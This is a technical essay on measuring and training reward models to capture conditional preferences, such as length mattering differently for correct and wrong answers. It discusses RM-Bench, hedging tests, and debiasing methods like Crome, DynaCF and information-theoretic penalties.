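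Repetition, examples and extra detail can all make a response longer, but people may welcome detail in an explanation while disliking repetition everywhere. A tester should choose one of these methods, give the rewriter the same instruction for explanations and summaries, and report that instruction with the result. Otherwise, an apparent preference for longer explanations but shorter summaries could arise because the rewriter added detail to the explanations and repetition to the summaries.

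## Testing whether one attribute's effect depends on another

Matched pairs that differ only in length show the average effect of length, which a tester can estimate separately for explanations and summaries. But the effect may also depend on another attribute of the response, such as correctness. People might prefer correct answers to be longer and wrong ones to be shorter, because a short wrong answer wastes less of their time. Averaging over correct and wrong answers can hide these preferences, just as averaging over prompts can.

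### Four responses to each prompt

To find out, a tester needs four responses to each prompt, covering every combination of long or short and correct or wrong. Write $r(1,1)$ for the score of the long correct response, $r(0,1)$ for short and correct, $r(1,0)$ for long and wrong, and $r(0,0)$ for short and wrong. The interaction is the effect of length on correct answers minus its effect on wrong ones:

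$$\big[r(1,1) - r(0,1)\big] - \big[r(1,0) - r(0,0)\big].$$

As before, the prompt's offset cancels inside each bracket, so the tester can average the interaction over many prompts.

Suppose people value a long correct answer at 3, a short correct one at 2, a short wrong one at 0 and a long wrong one at −1. Length is then worth $3 - 2 = +1$ in correct answers and $-1 - 0 = -1$ in wrong ones. The average effect is 0 and the interaction is $1 - (-1) = 2$. Here is how two invented reward models compare:

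| | Effect of length, correct answers | Effect of length, wrong answers | Average effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model that ignores length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with a fixed length bonus | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

People choose the longer answer 73% of the time when both answers are correct and 27% of the time when both are wrong. The model that ignores length predicts an even split in both cases, so it matches people's average exactly but has learned neither preference. The model with a fixed bonus for length correctly predicts that people prefer the longer of two correct answers, but it predicts the same for two wrong answers, where people prefer the shorter one. An audit of average effects would favour the model that ignores length and might flag the other for a length bias.

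The same interaction also describes how the effect of correctness depends on length. The effect of correctness is $3 - (-1) = 4$ in long answers and $2 - 0 = 2$ in short ones, again a difference of 2. People prefer the correct answer at both lengths, so only the strength of that preference changes. Their preference about length reverses, however, because they prefer longer answers when the answers are correct and shorter ones when they are incorrect. A tester should therefore report the separate effects along with the interaction.

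### Why reversals are firmer evidence

A difference in the size of an attribute's effect can depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose a reward model gives the long correct answer 4, the short correct one 2, the long wrong one 1 and the short wrong one 0.5. Length adds 2 points to correct answers and 0.5 to wrong ones, so the interaction is 1.5. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each score gives 2, 1, 0 and −1, so length now adds 1 point in both cases. The interaction disappears, although the four answers stay in the same order.

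Rescaling the scores can't remove a sign reversal if it keeps them in the same order. In the earlier example, the long correct answer would still score above the short correct one, and the long wrong answer would still score below the short wrong one. Unlike a difference only in the size of an effect, a reversal also violates preferential independence.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of the scores is fixed because a score gap should equal the log-odds of people's choices. Actual reward models don't follow this closely. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured the average score gap between better and worse responses on RewardBench 2. It was 10.7 for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. Taken literally, a gap of 10.7 means that people would choose the better response 99.998% of the time. An interaction of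 2 points could therefore be small for the Skywork model but large for the Allen Institute model.

Whether the size of the interaction matters depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so if an interaction vanishes on some scale, a model without an interaction would pick the same one of the four answers. Reinforcement learning averages scores, so the size matters there.

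### How much data the test needs

An interaction is harder to measure than an average effect. Suppose the effects of length on correct and wrong answers vary equally across prompts and are uncorrelated. The difference between them then has twice the standard error of their average, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many prompts. If the interaction is also only half as large as the average effect, detecting it with the same confidence takes sixteen times as many.

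Scoring more responses with a reward model takes little effort, so the number of human judgments usually limits what the test can detect. A reversal as strong as the one in the example is easy to detect. With 100 judgments on pairs where both answers are correct and 100 on pairs where both are wrong, rates of 73% and 27% each have a standard error of about 4 points. But if people chose the longer answer 60% of the time when both were correct and 50% when both were wrong, the tester would need nearly 400 judgments of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To show that a preference reverses, the tester must find a clearly positive effect for one kind of pair and a clearly negative effect for the other. A clear interaction isn't enough, because length could help in both cases by different amounts.

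The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations and 45 pairwise interactions, and the 23 features that Sharma and colleagues used have 253 pairwise interactions. Setting the attributes at random, as in a conjoint experiment, makes it unnecessary to write every combination, because each response contributes to the estimate of every interaction. But without stricter thresholds, even 45 tests would probably produce at least one false positive. It is better to choose in advance a few pairs that there is some reason to expect will interact. Even then, a third attribute could change how the two interact, which extends Kagan's objection to the additive fallacy from single attributes to pairs.

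### What RM-Bench measures

No published study seems to have run the whole test, which would cross two attributes, estimate the interaction in reward models and compare it with the interaction in people's choices on the same responses. The closest benchmark is RM-Bench, which crosses correctness with style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, maths and safety. Each has a correct and a wrong response (or, for safety, an appropriate and an inappropriate one), and each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

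- Easy: the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

A reward model is right if it scores the correct response higher. Accuracy has risen a great deal since 2024. The table combines results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

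| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, the best in 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

Generative judges have also reached this range. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% for a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B. So style rarely outweighs correctness in the best current models' judgments on these prompts.

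That is different from learning when people want more detail. In the worked example, people value both correct answers above both wrong ones. The model that ignores length and the model with a fixed bonus also rank the correct answers higher, so both would score 100% on every comparison. RM-Bench never compares a long correct response with a short correct one, the comparison that would show the preference about length.

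The score gaps contain more information than the accuracies. With people's values from the example, the four possible comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer have these gaps:

| Comparison | Group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct against short wrong | Easy | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Short correct against long wrong | Hard | 2 − (−1) = 3 |
| Long correct against long wrong | Normal | 3 − (−1) = 4 |
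| Short correct against short wrong | Normal | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The Easy gap minus the Hard gap always equals twice the average of the two length effects, which is zero here. The interaction is the difference between the two Normal gaps, $4 - 2 = 2$, and averaging those gaps hides it. Most readers of the benchmark compare Easy with Hard, which measures the average preference for style and cancels out the interaction.

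A reward model's score on the Hard group can improve without any sign of a conditional preference. Wang and colleagues reweighted the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model to make it do better on Hard and worse on Easy. Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and accuracy on Normal hardly changed. A fixed bonus for elaborate style helps in Easy comparisons, hurts in Hard ones and cancels in Normal ones, so we would expect shrinking that bonus to produce this pattern.

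Anyone with access to a reward model's scores could compute the interaction from the existing RM-Bench responses. To know whether it was the right size, or even the right sign, they would also need people to compare the styles within the correct responses and within the wrong ones.

### Edits that do different things to correct and wrong answers

If an edit has the same side effects on correct and wrong answers, they cancel out of the interaction. For example, if lengthening any answer also adds facts worth 0.2 points, the measured effect of length is 0.2 too high for both correct and wrong answers, but the difference between the two effects is right. The interaction is therefore less sensitive to imperfect edits than the separate effects are.

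The measured interaction is biased when the side effects differ. Lengthening a correct answer may add true facts worth 0.4, while lengthening a wrong one adds errors worth −0.4. The measured interaction is then 0.8, even if nobody cares about length. The preference in the worked example could easily arise this way, if people dislike long wrong answers because they contain more mistakes. Reber and colleagues' double rewrite wouldn't remove the problem, because it assumes there are no such differences.

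An apparent interaction can also arise when editing changes correct and wrong responses by different amounts. In RM-Bench's general-knowledge prompts, the detailed plain-text versions average 351 tokens (word fragments) for correct responses and 406 for wrong ones, while the short versions average 40 for both. A reward model that gave every token 0.01 points would show a length effect of 3.11 for correct responses and 3.66 for wrong ones. The difference would be an interaction of −0.55, even though the model rewards length identically in both cases. The maths responses are much better matched, with the detailed versions adding 181 and 183 tokens.

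A tester can reduce these problems by keeping the same single error in the short and long wrong answers, and by adding the same sentences to the correct and wrong answers when those sentences fit both. Short additions that fit any answer are the easiest to use.

### Hedging in right and wrong answers

Fein and colleagues used an addition of this kind. They compared direct answers ("The answer is ...") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."), using the same hedge for correct and wrong answers. In their view, a good reward model should prefer the direct version of a correct answer and the hedged version of a wrong one, so the hedge's effect on the score should change from negative to positive when the answer is wrong.

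The table gives results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, for five reward models before and after a correction that removes the direction associated with hedging from each model's internal state. The columns for correct answers cover only questions where the model scored the right answer highest when no answer was hedged.

| How often the model prefers the direct version | Correct, before | Wrong, before | Correct, after | Wrong, after |
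|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 64% | 62% | 58% | 51% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 97% | 63% | 17% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 100% | 94% | 70% | 30% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 96% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 98% | 65% | 53% |

Before the correction, all five models preferred directness whether or not the answer was right, much like the model with a fixed length bonus. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had already found that reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of the response's quality. After the correction, three of the five reversed their preference as Fein and colleagues wanted.

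Removing one direction probably revealed a conditional preference that the models already had but a strong default had hidden. Suppose directness added 6 points to the score of a correct answer and 4 to the score of a wrong one. The direct version would win nearly every time in both cases, so the win rates would look almost identical. Subtracting 5 from each effect leaves +1 and −1, so the models would now prefer directness only in correct answers, though the interaction is still 2. The correction need not subtract equal amounts, however, and Fein and colleagues report win rates for these comparisons, not score gaps, so their results can't confirm this explanation. A tester who recorded the gaps could check it.

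The corrected models' preference for directness may also depend on which answer they treat as correct, rather than which answer is correct. On questions where Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had scored a wrong answer highest, the corrected model preferred the direct version of the right answer only 34% of the time, compared with 65% on questions where the original model had scored the right answer highest. A model that can't identify the correct answer probably can't do better.

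One model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, showed the reversal without any correction. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with tempting wrong answers, it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time and the direct version of a correct answer 85% of the time (again on questions it got right). Testing on MMLU alone would not have shown this.

However, Fein and colleagues chose the target ranking themselves and did not ask people to compare the answers. Hosking and colleagues found that raters tend to overlook errors in assertive responses, so a fixed preference for directness might match people's actual choices.

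Their length test is less informative about interactions because it has only three of the four responses, with no verbose wrong answer. They compared wrong answers to school maths problems with correct answers of similar length and with much longer correct ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the correct answer 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. This shows a penalty for verbosity in correct answers, but we can't tell whether the penalty is the same, larger or smaller for wrong answers.

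### Comparing judges with people

Only one study here has all four combinations and human judgments on them, but it is older and tested general language models as judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 or 50 words, with different kinds of error, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed the instructions. Crowdworkers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 then compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores rescaled so that a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1.

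The paper reports the ratings but not the interactions, which we can calculate by subtraction. The table shows how many points higher the longer answers were rated than the shorter ones.

| Factual errors | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| One minor | 72 | 173 | 427 | 268 |
| Several minor | 80 | 151 | 355 | 291 |
| Several major | 88 | 60 | 151 | 197 |
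| Interaction (none minus several major) | 33 | 73 | 235 | 71 |

All four groups preferred longer answers at every level of accuracy. Length helped correct answers more than badly wrong ones, and this interaction was 235 points in GPT-4's ratings and 73 in the experts'. Most of that gap is a difference of scale, because GPT-4's ratings covered a range of 900 points while the experts' covered 330. Stretching the experts' ratings to the same range would raise their interaction to about 200.

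The experts' figure is also very uncertain. They judged only 200 pairs across 12 types of answer, so each type appeared in about 33 comparisons. By a rough calculation, the standard error of their interaction is at least 120 points, so the data can't show whether there is any interaction in the experts' judgments. Also, the short and long answers with several errors both contain about three errors, so the short ones have about twice as many errors per word, which might have made them look worse.

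More recent evidence covers either model judges or people, but not both. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares how model judges react to two kinds of extra length. When the longer response had been padded with filler, three judges preferred it, a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter response had been truncated from a complete answer, every judge chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. The Claude model's length preference therefore reversed depending on whether the extra text was useful. The paper has no human choices for comparison. Because the two kinds of pairs came from different edits, the result could equally reflect separate preferences about padding and completeness.

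Chen and colleagues found that length affected people's ratings more when the prompt was longer or the topic controversial, and that people penalised refusals less on controversial topics. These are interactions between an attribute and the prompt, and they did not check whether reward models share them. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on the same responses, but changed only one attribute at a time. Extending their length test to see whether length's effect depends on correctness would mean making a correct and a wrong version of each pair and collecting judgments on both, which doubles the number of pairs and judgments needed to test one interaction.

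## Training reward models to keep conditional preferences

A developer whose reward model fails these tests can change its training data, its loss or its structure. The right fix depends on how the model fails. One of the invented models in the reversal tests had an overriding default of 2 points in favour of length, and subtracting 2 from both its gaps repairs it. The model whose scores don't depend on the context has no conditional preference to uncover, so removing its default only makes it indifferent to length. It has to learn the preference from new data.

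Researchers designed most of the methods below to remove unwanted preferences, usually for long or flattering responses. Some of these methods can also teach conditional preferences, and some can destroy them.

### Adding training pairs

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds synthetic pairs of responses to the original human or AI choices. The responses in each causal pair differ in an attribute that should matter. To make these pairs, a language model reads a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and lists five attributes that determine quality for that prompt. It then rewrites the responses one attribute at a time, making the chosen response worse or the rejected one better. The better version gets the label "chosen".

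Crome's neutral pairs teach the model what to ignore. The researchers take two existing responses, attach them to an unrelated prompt and label them a tie. With $\Delta$ for the score gap, the loss for a tie is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest (0.69) when the gap is zero and rises to 1.13 when the gap is 2. People might not really be indifferent between two irrelevant responses, so the tie label is a decision by the researchers. But it is a useful one here. A fixed length bonus produces a gap under every prompt, so the neutral pairs push it towards zero. A model can satisfy them and still prefer longer explanations and shorter summaries.

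Crome also has a language model list the attributes that matter for each prompt. In a published example, the user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Elsewhere the paper names length and formatting as typical spurious attributes, but this user wants a table, so the version without one is labeled worse. For a summary, the list would probably include conciseness again, and for an explanation it might include depth. Crome could therefore teach the length preferences in the running example. However, the labels reflect a language model's view of what matters for each prompt, which may not match people's.

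Rewriting produces about ten new pairs for every original one. The researchers drop the pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well. They keep a causal pair only if that model gives the better version less than an 80% chance of winning, and a neutral pair only if its predicted win probability is below 30% or above 70%. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original. The table shows results for Bradley–Terry models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three runs.

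| Training | RewardBench | Its harder chat questions | Its safety questions | reWordBench | Held-out pairs from the original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 61.5% | 74.6% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 65.7% | 74.8% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 69.8% | 74.0% |

Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench comes mostly from the safety questions, and RRM does better on the harder chat questions. A version of Crome that compares two responses directly, instead of scoring each one, reached 87.8% on RewardBench.

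The researchers also tried tie labels under the *original* prompt. They rewrote the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one but kept its own style, then labelled the two a tie. This variant did best on reWordBench, where most edits shouldn't change the ranking. Training this way is riskier because it teaches the model that the remaining differences in length and tone don't matter for that prompt, even if people think they do.

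### Changing the weight of existing pairs

Another option is to keep the original pairs and let some of them count for less, much as Mao and colleagues postponed pairs with a large prompt-free gap. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the weight of pairs that the model seems to get right for superficial reasons. They use fixed rules to edit the chosen response, for example by removing headings, repeated sentences or confident phrases. During training, they compare the gap $m$ between the chosen and rejected response with the gap $m_k$ after each edit. The pair's sensitivity and weight are

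$$s = \text{average of } |m - m_k| + \mu \times \text{share of edits with } m_k < 0, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s),$$

where $\mu$ sets an extra penalty for edits that flip the preference. If the gap is 1.0 and two edits change it to 0.9 and 0.6, the sensitivity is 0.25 and the pair counts for 75% of its usual weight.

With Qwen3-4B, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on Hard comparisons and from 74.4% to 78.2% on Normal ones, but barely changed on Easy ones (91.3% to 91.1%). A fixed style bonus cancels out in Normal comparisons, so shrinking one would not produce the improvement there. The larger Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 72.2% to 74.2% overall. The method needs only 12% to 13% more computation, but it has to keep updating the weights, since weights calculated once before training made the 4B model worse than ordinary training did.

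The rules differ between general text, maths and code, but not between explanations and summaries. They also shorten a chosen response only if it is much longer than the rejected one, which can distort a length preference that people really have. As an extreme case, suppose the edit turns each long chosen response into the short one it beat. The edit then removes the whole gap $g$, so pairs that the longer response won get weight $w = \max(0.1, 1-|g|)$, while pairs that the shorter response won keep their full weight. For explanations, where the longer response wins 80% of the time, training settles where

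$$0.8\,w\,\sigma(-g) = 0.2\,\sigma(g), \quad\text{or}\quad e^g = 4w.$$

This gives a gap of about 0.56 instead of 1.39. The same calculation for summaries gives −3.69 instead of −1.39. The model still prefers longer explanations and shorter summaries, but it gives the longer explanation a 64% chance of winning instead of 80%, and the longer summary a 2% chance instead of 20%. Real edits are milder because they target redundant text and must preserve most of the wording. They would still favour shorter responses if people like some of the text that the rules count as redundant.

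### Hiding an attribute from the score

A developer who knows which attribute is causing trouble can try to make the model blind to it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a small classifier alongside the reward model. For each pair $i$, the classifier sees the difference $h_i$ between the model's internal states for the chosen and rejected responses, and guesses a label $b_i$, such as whether the chosen response is longer. The reward model pays a penalty if the classifier does better on the pair's own label than on labels from other pairs:

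$$\text{penalty} = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \Big[\log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \text{average over } j \text{ of } \log q(b_j \mid h_i)\Big],$$

where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to a label. If the chosen response is longer in half the pairs and the classifier gives the correct label 90% every time, the penalty is about 1.10. If it can only guess 50%, the penalty is zero. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty.

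To remove several biases at once, Li and colleagues add a classifier and a penalty for each bias. They tested this on length and on the phrase "Yes, you are right.", which they had inserted into 40% of the training data, usually in the chosen response.

| Penalty | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy when the rejected response has the phrase | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 82.6% | 67.3% |
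| Length only | 0.424 | – | 68.4% |
| Phrase only | – | 88.6% | – |
| Both | 0.445 | 84.4% | 70.0% |

Penalizing both biases at once reduced each one less than penalizing it alone, but more than using no penalty. RM-Bench accuracy was highest with both penalties. In a separate experiment that penalized only length, training took 67 minutes instead of 50.

The penalty applies to every prompt, and its effect on a conditional preference depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model has learned both length preferences exactly. With equal numbers of explanations and summaries, it scores the chosen response higher in 80% of pairs, whether that response is longer or shorter. The classifier therefore can't use the score gap to predict which response is longer, and the model need not incur a penalty. If three quarters of the prompts ask for explanations, the model scores the chosen response higher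 in 92% of pairs where that response is longer, but in only 57% where it is shorter. The classifier can use this difference to predict which response is longer, so the model is penalized for matching people's preferences.

Applying the penalty separately to explanations and summaries would make this worse, because length perfectly predicts the model's preference within each group. A better approach is to apply the penalty only to kinds of prompt where matched pairs show that people don't care about the attribute.

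*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) goes further in the same direction. It splits the model's internal representation into causal and non-causal factors, treats length and sycophancy as non-causal, and computes the score from the causal factors alone. If the split worked perfectly, the score could not reflect a preference about length under any prompt.

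Fein and colleagues made a gentler correction for directness by subtracting a default. This method doesn't require retraining the model, but it works only on some biases, which they distinguish from those that resist this kind of linear correction.

### Rewarding responses that reflect the prompt

The methods so far are meant to weaken the influence of superficial features, but Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the influence of the prompt. They reason that a program should be able to roughly infer a prompt from a response that addresses it. They collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from features of each response. The four responses differ in style but share a prompt, so the decoder does best by relying on what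 they have in common. The decoder's squared error, $s$, is low if the response reflects the prompt well.

The loss for a chosen response with score $r_c$ and error $s_c$, and a rejected one with $r_r$ and $s_r$, is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k(s_c - s_r)\big).$$

If raters choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $p$, the score gap that minimises this loss is

$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - k(s_1 - s_2).$$

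In effect, the model learns the ordinary score minus $k$ times the error, $ks$. Suppose raters choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ 80% of the time, which gives $y_1$ an ordinary score 1.39 higher. If $ks$ is 0.5 lower for $y_1$, the gap grows to 1.89. If $ks$ is 2 higher for $y_1$, the gap becomes −0.61, and the model scores $y_2$ higher even though most raters chose $y_1$. The method deliberately departs from people's choices, so it depends on the assumption that reflecting the prompt makes a response better.

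The decoder had a lower error on the original response than on a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance between chosen and rejected responses (48.7%). Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the decoder adds information that preference labels don't contain, but it also means that the decoder's errors don't predict which response people prefer. RewardBench accuracy still rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for a model with 9 billion parameters, above RRM's 85.9%, and from 72.5% to 74.5% for one with 2 billion, below RRM's 75.5%. Training the decoder took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card, and the method also requires generating three extra responses per prompt.

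This approach might preserve some conditional preferences. If all four responses to a request for a summary are short, their shortness helps identify the prompt, and the decoder may learn to use it. But the theory behind the method assumes that superficial features are independent of the prompt. Lu and colleagues report almost no correlation between length and the decoder's error, but this doesn't show whether the method preserves conditional preferences, because opposite correlations for explanations and summaries would cancel out.

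The assumption can fail on harmful requests. The better response is often to refuse, but a refusal reflects the prompt less well than a harmful answer does. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one. The larger model's accuracy fell even though Lu and colleagues had switched off the extra term for the roughly 7% of training pairs where the chosen response seemed most off-topic. Staying close to the prompt makes a response better on most prompts but worse on harmful ones, so a general rule that favours it removes part of a conditional preference.

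### A separate score for each attribute

A reward model can also score each attribute separately and combine the scores with weights that depend on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, s_k(x,y).$$

Suppose a long response scores 2 for thoroughness and 0 for conciseness, and a short one scores 0 and 2. For explanations, with weights of 0.85 on thoroughness and 0.15 on conciseness, the long response scores 1.7 and the short one 0.3, a gap of 1.4. For summaries, swapping the weights makes the gap −1.4. If the weights can't be negative, this reversal requires two scores, because changing the weight on a single length score could change the size of the gap but not its sign.

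This structure makes a conditional preference visible, because a tester can read the weights for any prompt. The model still needs informative training pairs to learn the right weights. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, they can't reward length in correct answers and penalize it in wrong ones. One of the attribute scores would have to include that interaction, which would make that score's label misleading.

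ArmoRM, which the prompt-replacement tests included, is a well-known model of this type with 19 labelled scores. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether each score predicts human judgments better than chance. On RewardBench and HelpSteer2, 17 or 18 scores do, but on HH-RLHF only one does. The author concludes that whether the labels are meaningful depends on the evaluation data as well as the model.

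Even the good results don't show that the scores measure the attributes they're named for. A "correctness" score could predict people's choices because it measures general quality, and a perfectly accurate verbosity score might not predict them at all. A better test is to compare matched pairs of responses that differ only in an added factual error. The error should lower the correctness score and leave the verbosity score about the same. If every score falls, the scores don't measure separate attributes, and changing their weights won't have the intended effect.

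*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) also finds component scores, but without labels, by extracting them from the main directions in which the internal representations of chosen and rejected responses differ. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, the first of these scores follows the majority's preference and the others specialise in particular attributes. The method adapts the model to different people by fitting the weights to a small set of choices. Those weights account for differences between raters, but not between prompts. A developer could instead fit separate weights for summaries and explanations, which would take far fewer judgments than retraining the whole model.

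### When a correction goes too far

The methods differ in where they treat an attribute as irrelevant.

| Method | What it discourages | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Crome | Any preference between two irrelevant responses | Unrelated prompts only |
| DynaCF | Preferences that depend on format, padding or tone | Everywhere, with different rules for maths and code |
| Li and colleagues | Any use of the attributes the developer names | Every prompt |
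| Lu and colleagues | Responses that don't reflect the prompt | Every prompt, though what counts depends on the prompt |
| Attribute scores with prompt-dependent weights | Nothing by design | – |

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of over-correction. The table shows how a stronger length penalty affected RM-Bench accuracy.

| Strength of penalty | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
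| $\lambda = 1$ | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% | 69.4% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% | 70.2% |

The stronger penalty gives the better overall score, but accuracy fell by 14 points on Easy comparisons and by 2 even on Normal ones. Li and colleagues also report a significant drop on RewardBench, and they recommend $\lambda = 1$.

General accuracy is a poor early warning because it falls very little when a reward model loses a preference that affects few pairs. If 5% of the pairs in a benchmark depend on an 80% preference about length, a model that becomes indifferent to length loses only 1.5 points overall. Every method here gained more than that on at least one benchmark, so the loss would be easy to miss. Crome's accuracy on held-out pairs from its original dataset was 0.6 points lower than with ordinary training, which could be a loss of this kind or noise.

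None of these evaluations checks whether a preference between the same two responses reverses when the prompt changes. Several also count indifference as success. Li and colleagues reduced a model's preference for bold text from 89% to 51.2% and for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%, close to the 50% they call ideal. That target was reasonable in their experiment because they had added false labels in favour of formatting. It would be a mistake for ordinary responses if people share the preference for structure that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Reducing that preference across the board was also one of the corrections that didn't help in the Bharadwaj study. Lu and colleagues similarly compared lengthened and shortened versions of the same responses. The ordinary model favoured one length about three quarters of the time and the new model split about evenly, but nobody asked people which versions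 they preferred.

Testing the chatbot doesn't answer the question either. A chatbot trained with Li and colleagues' reward model averaged 679 tokens per response, down from 754, and won 54.3% of comparisons with the original chatbot. Some explanations could still have become too short without it being visible in those averages.

Any correction is safer if it targets the gap that matches people's choices for each kind of prompt, which is zero only where people are indifferent. To do this, developers can run the reversal test before and after training and use the results, along with general accuracy, to set values like $\lambda$.

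### Which pairs to buy first

Pitis and colleagues' fine-tuned model shows that training directly on reversals can work very well, but their data were synthetic. A developer who wants a reward model to match people's preferences needs human judgments, and has to decide which cases to collect them for.

A developer can label pairs as ties without collecting human judgments if the responses differ only in ways that should make no difference, such as extra spaces. Human judgments are more useful for attributes that people might want in one context and not in another, such as length, tone, detail or agreement with the user.

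New data collection should start with the combinations missing from the existing data. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with stated criteria, the first 3,000 mismatched choices helped the adversarial model more than the next 12,000 did, so it is better to collect a few pairs for every missing combination than many for one.

A few judgments are enough to show the direction of a strong preference. If people choose the longer response 80% of the time, the majority of 11 independent judgments will favour it about 99% of the time. For a 60% preference, 11 judgments give the right direction only 75% of the time, and it takes about 100 to reach 98%. Suppose a developer can collect 2,000 judgments and wants to examine ten attributes across eight kinds of prompt. Collecting 11 judgments for each of the 80 combinations uses 880. Scoring the same pairs with the reward model costs almost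 nothing and shows where it disagrees with people. The remaining 1,120 judgments allow about 100 more for each of 11 combinations.

The developer should choose those 11 by how many errors they cause. Reversing a preference that 80% of people hold lowers overall accuracy by 3 points if it happens on 5% of all prompts, while reversing one that 60% hold lowers it by only 2 points even on 10% of prompts. If people split evenly, the pairs are still useful as ties, but only for that kind of prompt.

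Where possible, raters should judge the same two responses under both prompts. Nobody then has to write new responses, and any side effects of the edit are the same in both contexts. This works only if both responses make sense under both prompts, as they do for the question about the blue sky and the museum caption.

Raters should also judge the edited responses. When Liu and colleagues trained on their edited responses but kept the original labels, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to between 73.8% and 74.4%. An edit may remove the reason a rater chose the response, in which case the old label is wrong.

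Training usually works better with single judgments on many different pairs, so that the model doesn't just learn the content of a few. A test set still needs several judgments per pair. The developer should set aside some prompts for testing before training starts and keep every pair written for those prompts out of the training data.
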